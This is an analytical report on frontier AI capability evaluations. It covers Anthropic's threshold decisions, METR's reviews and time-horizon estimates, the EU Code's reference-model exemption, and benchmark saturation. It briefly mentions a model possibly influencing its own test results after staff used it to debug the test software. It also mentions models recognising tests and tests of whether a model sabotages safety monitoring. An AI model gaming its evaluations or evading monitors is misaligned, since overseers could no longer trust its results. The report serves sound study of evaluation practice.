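Opus 4.6 fell short on two of the seven tasks. If either task were necessary for a junior researcher's job, failing it would rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic did not argue this, presumably because many competent junior researchers couldn't quickly write the compiler that one of the tasks requires either. It estimates that the complex compiler tests represent 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 also narrowly failed a software test for a lower threshold whose safeguards Anthropic had already put in place, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 problems when it needed 22.5. A model can therefore fail a test for a lower threshold while passing most of the tests for a higher one, which suggests that at least some of these tests are poor proxies for the thresholds.

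Anthropic decided that its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it asked 16 of its technical employees whether better tools and software around the model could, within three months, make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

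Explaining their answers, the employees said Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, but managed week-long, ambiguous tasks badly, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. They estimated that the model increased their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic's records of internal use also contained many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence fits the ruling-out argument better than the survey does, because the failures came from the actual job. But Anthropic called these measurements preliminary and didn't say how many such tasks there were.

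For its biology decision, Anthropic also relied less on automated tests and more on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, and on experts who probed the model for dangerous help. Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of the automated tests, and it was the first Anthropic model to pass all six tasks in one computational set. In one uplift study, experts with access to the model wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus that is hard to reconstruct. The protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have doubted that the model was below the risk threshold only if the average had been under 1.8.

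In earlier rounds of that study, the limit was 4.5 errors. Anthropic lowered it after consulting experts about which errors would matter in a real laboratory, which makes it easier to conclude that a model is not dangerous. The change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6, because its users exceeded both limits. But a future model whose users averaged three errors would be within the old limit but not the new one. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because participants had three days with Opus 4.6, four with Claude Opus 4.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.

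Anthropic called its case for ruling out dangerous AI research capabilities in Opus 4.6 "more tenuous than for any previous model". Under time pressure, staff had also used the model to debug the software that was testing it. The company considered the risk small, but acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use this kind of access to influence its own test results.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the survey when Anthropic used it again in a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but finds the evidence inadequate to show this. The most reassuring answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the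 same answer as one who put it at zero.

METR also found that the survey's title and wording could have nudged people towards low answers, and so could the decision to follow up only with the five people whose answers implied more danger. One of the five had never directly answered the question. So the accurate summary was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up. METR's own experiments had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI changes their work.

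METR also objected that even a perfect survey would have asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though AI could not fully replace any researcher.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Developers don't have evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a model, so it can only confirm the decision afterward.

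### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known test result for a model is its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first times people on a set of software tasks and then has the model attempt them. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

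*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* = *h* the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model whose 50% horizon is 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. With β = 0.5 the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon is only 45 minutes.

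METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 60 hours. A customer who wants to know what the model can usually do would use the 12-hour estimate. Someone who wants to rule out that it can do a week's work, say 40 hours, needs the upper bound, because they need to know how capable the model could be, given the evidence. Since the upper bound is above 40 hours, the evidence doesn't rule this out, even though the best estimate is far lower.

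The upper bound was so high because Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the suite, leaving METR with too few tasks that it failed. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the estimate depends most on tasks where a model succeeds about half the time, and for Opus 4.6 these were long tasks, which are scarce in the suite. The many short tasks it solved show that its horizon isn't very low but not how high it could be, so the uncertainty is much greater above the estimate than below it.

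More long tasks would help. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was again about five times the central estimate. Adding long tasks is also slow and expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

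The central estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the logistic curve becomes flatter, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to roughly 7 hours. Both corrections suggest that the headline figure overstated the model's capability, but neither makes up for the missing long tasks.

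Even a tight upper bound would not have answered Anthropic's question of whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate a researcher's work. METR's tasks have answers that a tester can score, whereas the week-long work that Anthropic's employees found difficult for Opus 4.6 was ambiguous and involved weighing the organisation's priorities. A low bound on scorable tasks would be good evidence against full automation, because researchers have to do those tasks too, but a high bound would not show that the model could also do the ambiguous work.

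### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the simplest response is to act as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to SmarterX, a consultancy, this was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards in the company's policy. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

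Precaution works well when the safeguards already exist and applying them does less harm than a mistake would. Anthropic took a partly precautionary approach again with Opus 4.6. The AI R&D-4 threshold required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic prepared such a document, the Sabotage Risk Report, because it did not want compliance to depend on a subjective judgement of capability. The weakness of the employee survey therefore mattered less than it seems, since the main safeguards under that threshold would have been the same if all 16 employees had given the opposite answer. At the next level, AI R&D-5, Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards and had not worked them out in detail, so it could not simply have applied them early.

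Developers can also replace the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the new research threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model reaches it when the company's progress in AI capabilities is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. This addresses METR's objection that progress could accelerate before AI replaces researchers. But no single test can show whether a model has reached the threshold, because the company has to measure its own pace and estimate what that pace would have been without AI.

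A third option is for developers to argue that the model is safe for reasons other than a lack of dangerous capabilities. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A safety case can include ruling out dangerous capabilities, but it can also rest on containment, monitoring, or evidence that the model does not tend to do harm.

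Anthropic's August report is similar. Its argument about models acting against human wishes consists of eight claims, only one of which rules out a capability, by saying that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others are that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, that existing controls would probably limit the harm, and that the company has considered the right dangers. Some of the claims are less definite than a pass or fail on a test would suggest. For example, Anthropic describes certain harms as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Such an argument can still hold if a benchmark is no longer usable, but readers have to assess many more assumptions to know how much to trust it.

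### What the newest decisions rest on

Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Restricting access this way is useful whether or not the model has crossed the next threshold.

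Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its current biology thresholds. Experts worked with the model on demanding scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel minor variations on existing work were. But the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. The low feasibility scores are evidence against a dangerous capability, but Anthropic still had to judge whether they were low enough. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

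The decision on AI research is harder to defend. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report, which METR had access to, gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which, given the uncertainty, is little evidence that the company was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

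METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If only AI's share counts towards the threshold, a doubled pace counts as about 1.8 times the previous one.

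Outsiders can't easily check which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold reached, a decision Mowshowitz rejects.

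When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because models' actions in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain of its earlier reasoning. METR's external tests were consistent with the company's overall assessment.

OpenAI, by contrast, declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a judgment based on the model's performance across its tests. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench did not by itself establish dangerous hacking ability, but it meant that the benchmark could no longer help to rule it out. Wrongly declaring a threshold reached denies legitimate users some access, while wrongly ruling it out could leave a dangerous tool without adequate safeguards, so ruling it out requires stronger evidence.

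In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This result is evidence of the model's tendencies rather than its abilities, and applying it to ordinary use requires judging that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

### Whether judgement is good enough

Anthropic defends its use of judgement by saying that no fixed set of tasks can represent the work its thresholds concern. Biologists already assess what models can do by working with them, and Anthropic argues that evaluations of long research projects may need expert opinion for the same reason. It also expects that measuring AI's effect on real research in the company could be more accurate than building another benchmark. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because Opus 4.6 passed five of the seven research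 tests but still failed at ordinary tasks that a new employee could have done. Following the scores mechanically would have overstated its abilities.

Critics mostly accept that judgement is necessary but object to how companies use it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the model's release but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he rated other companies' systems as worse. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier AI practices often diverge from established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. Anthropic set no threshold in advance for when its survey answers would count as a warning. Five employees initially said that replacement was likely or already possible, and a threshold might have led to a larger study instead of five conversations.

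METR recommends surveying more people, describing how much experience each has with the model, using neutral wording, and letting respondents give any percentage, or at least choose "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. It also suggests tracking the company's research spending and how efficiently its algorithms use computing power, since these might show an acceleration before employees notice one.

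Fixing the criteria in advance matters most when models improve gradually. Anthropic declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 because a model can cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains. Experts can miss a crossing in the same way if they compare each model mainly with the one before it. No employee in the Opus 4.6 survey rated its improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the previous jump. This is reassuring about the size of the latest improvement, but it doesn't show how close the model had come to the threshold.

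## Treating a new model as safe because it scores no higher than an old one

Appendix 2 of the EU Code of Practice's safety chapter lets a developer that has shown one model to be acceptably safe rely on that work for the next one. If the earlier model counts as a "safe reference model" and the new one is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip some checks on the new model, including tests by independent evaluators.

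The rule makes most sense for models that a company releases together. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of Anthropic training its largest model, Opus, alongside the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it should have little extra to do for them. Repeating weeks of expert testing on a plainly weaker model would add little. The rule is riskier for a successor that may be stronger. The evidence of similarity comes partly from benchmarks, and the old model may already be so close to the maximum score that a stronger one could not score much higher.

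### The reference model and the three conditions

The European Commission's text sets three requirements for a reference model. The model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, and the developer must have judged its risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but it assumes this about another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters, so a rival's closed model will rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

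A reference model that was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 doesn't need to have completed the assessment. This exemption has limited effect, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference model, and a model from early 2025 is a poor match for a frontier model in late 2026.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
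2. The new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the old model's, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

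The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on hacking. The Code doesn't define "light-weight", but it seems to mean automated question sets rather than uplift studies.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that defining "similar models" too broadly could open "a big loop-hole". It let developers reuse risk analysis only for models derived directly from the reference model, such as compressed or fine-tuned copies. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed this as a way to avoid duplicated work. A separate rule excused other similar models from external assessment, but only if they had no additional capabilities. The final text has one rule for both kinds of model and allows minor increases. It is stricter about benchmarks for derived models, because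 the draft asked only for general benchmarks and the final text also requires benchmarks for the specific risk.

### What the developer can skip

| Normal duty | When the developer can skip it |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
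| Send an updated Model Report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If the model is similarly safe on every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If the model is similarly safe |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework where this is necessary | If all the company's models are similarly safe |

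The developer still has to identify the risks, run the comparison, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the choice of reference model and the claim of similarity. The Code doesn't expressly excuse the developer from its own internal evaluations, but it refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment without listing them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, treats this as permission for lighter evaluations and simpler reports. The template keeps the full assessment for any risk on which the two models are not similar.

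Outside testing and publication can therefore lapse at the same time, which makes a mistaken comparison harder to catch. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code's narrow publication duties for reducing public scrutiny of how developers manage risk. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by requiring the companies it covers to publish a summary for each new frontier model.

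The Code also exempts developers from having to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, and the exemption covers more models each time a stronger open one appears. The Code doesn't specify how to show that a model is less capable, or what to do with one that is weaker overall but better at hacking.

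To be exempt from the security duties, a developer has to show that its model is weaker, so a tie near a benchmark's maximum score doesn't help. But the same tie is the result a developer needs for the exemption under Appendix 2.

### A tie near the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and faults in about 25 of them keep even an excellent model from scoring much above 95%. The old model scores 94.0%, and the new one averages 94.5% over two runs. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of similar questions. For the old model it is

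√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points, and it is almost the same for the new one. A difference of half a point is well within chance, so the developer could truthfully report that the test shows no increase.

However, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The old model missed only 5 of the 475 sound questions, so a successor could gain at most one percentage point. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes on those questions would score 94.9%. Comparing the models question by question removes some of the chance error but doesn't raise the maximum possible gain. Even if the new model answered all 475 sound questions correctly, it would differ from the old one on only five of them. The probability of five differences all favouring the same model by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

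This could happen with a real benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so if Astra became a reference model, every successor would meet the second condition on that test, no matter how good it was at hacking.

Read as a whole, though, the Code doesn't let a developer treat a new model as safe on the basis of a tie with an old one alone. It requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A test that can't separate the leading models hardly fits that description. The Code's standards for rigorous evaluation also mention statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. That chance is very small when models score close to the maximum.

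The new model must also score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, so a clear gain on one harder test defeats the claim. For example, GPT-6 Astra barely beat its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks, but its clear gain on ExploitGym would have ruled out the exemption for hacking.

The third condition covers evidence from outside the benchmarks. If the new model took far more computing power to train, can use new tools or works for longer on each problem, the developer has to consider whether this increases the risk. The developer's marketing also counts as evidence. Companies seldom launch a flagship model without announcing what it does better, and a regulator can compare the announcement with the claim that the new model is similar to the old one.

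Finally, the developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. A strict method would require the new model to score lower than the old one by more than chance could explain. In the example, it would have to score about 91% or less, so 94.5% would fail. But the Code doesn't prescribe a method, and a margin of a few points only accounts for chance error. It can't reveal an improvement that the questions are too easy to measure.

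"Negligible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the error must be tiny, in which case 500 questions are far too few, since reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 56,000. The half-point gain is easily small enough if the word means only that the developer may ignore small differences.

Much therefore depends on how the developer chooses the benchmarks, decides which differences are negligible, minor or material, and sets the size of the safety margin. The third condition mentions only "known" differences and other reasonable grounds for concern, and a developer that runs fewer hard tests will know of fewer differences.

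The AI Office, which receives the justification, can correct for this, most usefully by checking whether the chosen benchmarks could have detected an increase. A developer could demonstrate this with a test on which the reference model scores about 50%. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores would be about 3 points, so a 10-point gain would be easy to distinguish from noise.

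### Whether an exempted model can become the next reference

If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, a series of small increases might add up to a large one without any outside test. The Code doesn't address this directly, but its wording suggests that a model that skipped parts of the risk assessment and mitigation process can't serve as a reference. Apart from models that predate the chapter, a reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". When a model loses its exemption, Appendix 2 requires the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that same process, so the skipped parts belong to the full process.

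The better reading of the Code is that a model can't become a reference after using an exemption from part of the assessment, such as external testing. A developer could argue that an exempted model has completed everything it had to, because the Code requires the full process before any model goes on the market and builds the exception for external testing into its rules. But this makes it hard to explain why the Code later describes the exempted parts as still to be completed. Skipping only the public summary shouldn't disqualify a model, because publication isn't part of the assessment process.

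On this reading, developers can't use the exemption to let small increases add up. Suppose a developer's reference model scores 60% on a suitable test, and the developer treats a gain of one point as minor. The fifth model in the series is still compared with the reference model, so if it scores 65% it needs a full assessment. The AI Office could remove the remaining doubt by stating this rule explicitly.

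A reference model can also lose its status, for example if an incident or a better test gives reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it. Otherwise, the developer must meet all the Code's duties for that model and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the dependent model during the six months, but other duties still apply. A serious incident involving the reference model is a reason to update the dependent model's report within a reasonable time, and if the developer finds that the dependent model's own risks are unacceptable, it must act on them. The six months are therefore mainly time to replace missing evidence. But six months is long at the current pace of releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra in much less time, so an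 exempted model could be obsolete before any outside evaluator examined it.

### When an upgrade needs a new assessment

Developers also need a rule for upgrading models they have already assessed. METR's template cites Commission guidance that further development from the same initial large training run is part of the original model's life cycle, so a new version isn't necessarily a new model legally. But if a deliberate change materially alters what a model can do, the developer must complete the full assessment before making the change available.

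To notice such changes, companies that sign the Code must set trigger points for lighter tests in their own frameworks. They can base these on factors such as time, computing power, stage of development or access to tools. METR's template includes a trigger at each doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Its other triggers come after each later phase of training, before the model gets new tools, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

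A trigger for new testing based on computing power works even if every benchmark is at its ceiling, but it misses improvements that come from better tools or from letting the model work for longer. The result also depends on which version the company measures from. Suppose a new test is required when effective compute doubles, and three upgrades each multiply it by 1.5, for a total increase of about 3.4 times. If the company measures from the previous version, none of the upgrades triggers a test, but if it measures from the last assessed version, the second upgrade does.

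Reassessing risk on a regular schedule catches gradual change from any source. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition covered an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A rule that required assessment only at release would not have covered that model. But a sudden jump in capability soon after a report could go unassessed until the next one, so a company also needs to reassess risk when a model measurably improves, using tests hard enough to show the improvement.

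An older METR template lets a developer skip some or all of the process after a minor modification if the reasons for accepting the original model's risk "clearly apply" to the new version. The evidence the developer needs therefore depends on why the original was acceptable. If the original was too weak to do harm, the developer has to show that the new version is still too weak. If it was capable but well protected, whether the safeguards still work matters more than equal benchmark scores.

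Meta's handling of an upgrade in 2026 was closer to this approach than to a comparison of scores. The company published its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) on 28 April and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on an upgraded version, on 3 June. It assessed the upgrade again instead of relying on the earlier results, and the new assessment included how well the model refused hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that the original model's safeguards were still adequate and kept them. It had declined to sign the Code when it came out, so this isn't an example of Appendix 2 in use.

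## How benchmarks stop telling new models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Customers then can't use it to see which of two leading models is better, and regulators can't use it to see whether a new model is more capable than its reference model. Developers can't use it to rule out a dangerous capability either, because every strong model passes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model had saturated three benchmarks: ExploitBench; FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a model has to work out.

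### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are approaching the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are tied but still well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated.

Suppose the five best models all score about 30% on a hacking test. The test doesn't separate them today, but a new training method could break the tie. In conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where this happened. A developer can still cite the low scores as evidence that none of the models can do most of the tasks. If all five score 97%, the developer can no longer make that argument, and a better model can beat them by at most three percentage points.

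Telling saturation from stagnation requires knowing the highest achievable score, which is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known software flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and analyses AI benchmarks, puts the highest achievable CyberGym score at 95% or lower because some descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It assumes a maximum of 65% for ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators think a full exploit is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. If OpenAI used the same settings, Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym was about two-thirds of the achievable score.

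Sometimes nobody knows the highest score a model could achieve on a benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that, in data up to March 2026, the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The top scores seemed to have stalled at around 80%, but the models may have been closer to the true ceiling than this suggests, because OpenAI had found that some of the benchmark's automatic checks reject correct solutions. The models' general capabilities still differed, since their scores on a test of scientific reasoning were 9.1 points apart.

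Scores also depend on the test setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that anyone could calculate from published scores. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, then kept those with clear scoring rules and reasonably current results. They added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps, and ended up with 60 text-based benchmarks.

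For each benchmark, they compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. The gap matters only in relation to the chance error in the scores, which they estimated as

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *m* )

where *m* is the effective number of questions. In the ordinary formula *m* would be the actual number, *n*, but the study used its square root. The gap measured in standard errors is then *R*, and the saturation index is *S*:

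*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.3 to 0.7 moderate. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark with 400 questions.

| Best and fifth-best scores | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* | Label |
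|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 20 (the square root of 400) | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 | Very high |
| 92% and 90% | 400 | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.38 | Moderate |
| 32% and 30% | 20 | 14.6 points | 0.14 | 0.98 | Very high |

The first two rows describe the same scores on the same test, and the label changes from very high to moderate only because of how the formula counts the questions. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Otherwise, the largest would have had almost no chance error and an index near zero. This is a reasonable way to put very different tests on one scale, but the real standard error in the example is 2 points rather than 9.

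In the study, using the full number of questions leaves the benchmarks in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) keep their label, and most of the others move to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore much better at showing on which benchmarks the top models' scores are closer together than at counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

The top models can also be indistinguishable under a moderate label. In the second row, the gap is about one standard error, but the usual test for a real difference requires 1.96. A gap of 1.96 standard errors would give an index of about 0.02. Meeting that threshold with scores of 92% and 90% would take about 1,570 questions.

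The third row shows that the index also can't separate saturation from stagnation. The study defines the two differently, but the formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models tied at around 30% even get a higher index than five tied at around 90%, because chance error is larger in the middle of the scale. Anyone using the index to judge whether a test can still rule out a dangerous capability needs to look at the scores as well.

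### What the 60 benchmarks showed

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The exact count depends on the measure's use of a square root, but saturation was clearly common. Even among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

That simple age trend was not statistically significant. But when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for benchmarks that don't change, but the study can't show that this is the cause. The older benchmarks also had more known faults, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

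The result for size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have the same gap between their top models, the one with more questions always gets a lower index. Larger tests do measure small differences better, but the correlation is weak evidence that they stay useful for longer.

The study found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, which has attracted attention because many people expect secrecy to protect a benchmark. The slides list the protective effect of private tests among the myths the study refutes. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. The results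 show that private benchmarks can become saturated, but they don't rule out a substantial benefit from privacy.

Other design choices made little difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated no more slowly than multiple-choice ones, and tests in several languages looked less saturated mainly because they were newer. However, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, although age still complicates the comparison.

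### What a ceiling does to a risk assessment

When a model gets about half the questions on a good test right, its score shows that it can do at least this much and, if the elicitation was thorough, not much more. A score near the test's maximum shows only the least the model can do.

Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Claude Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. If those 35 were a random sample of similar puzzles, we could be 95% confident that the model would solve at least 92% of such puzzles. But a model that could do nothing harder would get the same perfect score as one that could take over a bank's network.

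AISI had this problem with its own suite of short hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The estimates for both models therefore have very wide upper error bars, as did the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks.

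AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on its simulated networks. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI tell models apart and compare results over time, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

### Hacking benchmarks in 2026

The public hacking benchmarks went through this cycle unusually fast. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on Cybench, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an online transcription of the hacking chapter in Mythos Preview's system card. Cybench alone therefore showed no improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

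Other tests in the same card showed a large gap between the two models. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave the models crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build working exploits. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. Anthropic concluded in April that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models.

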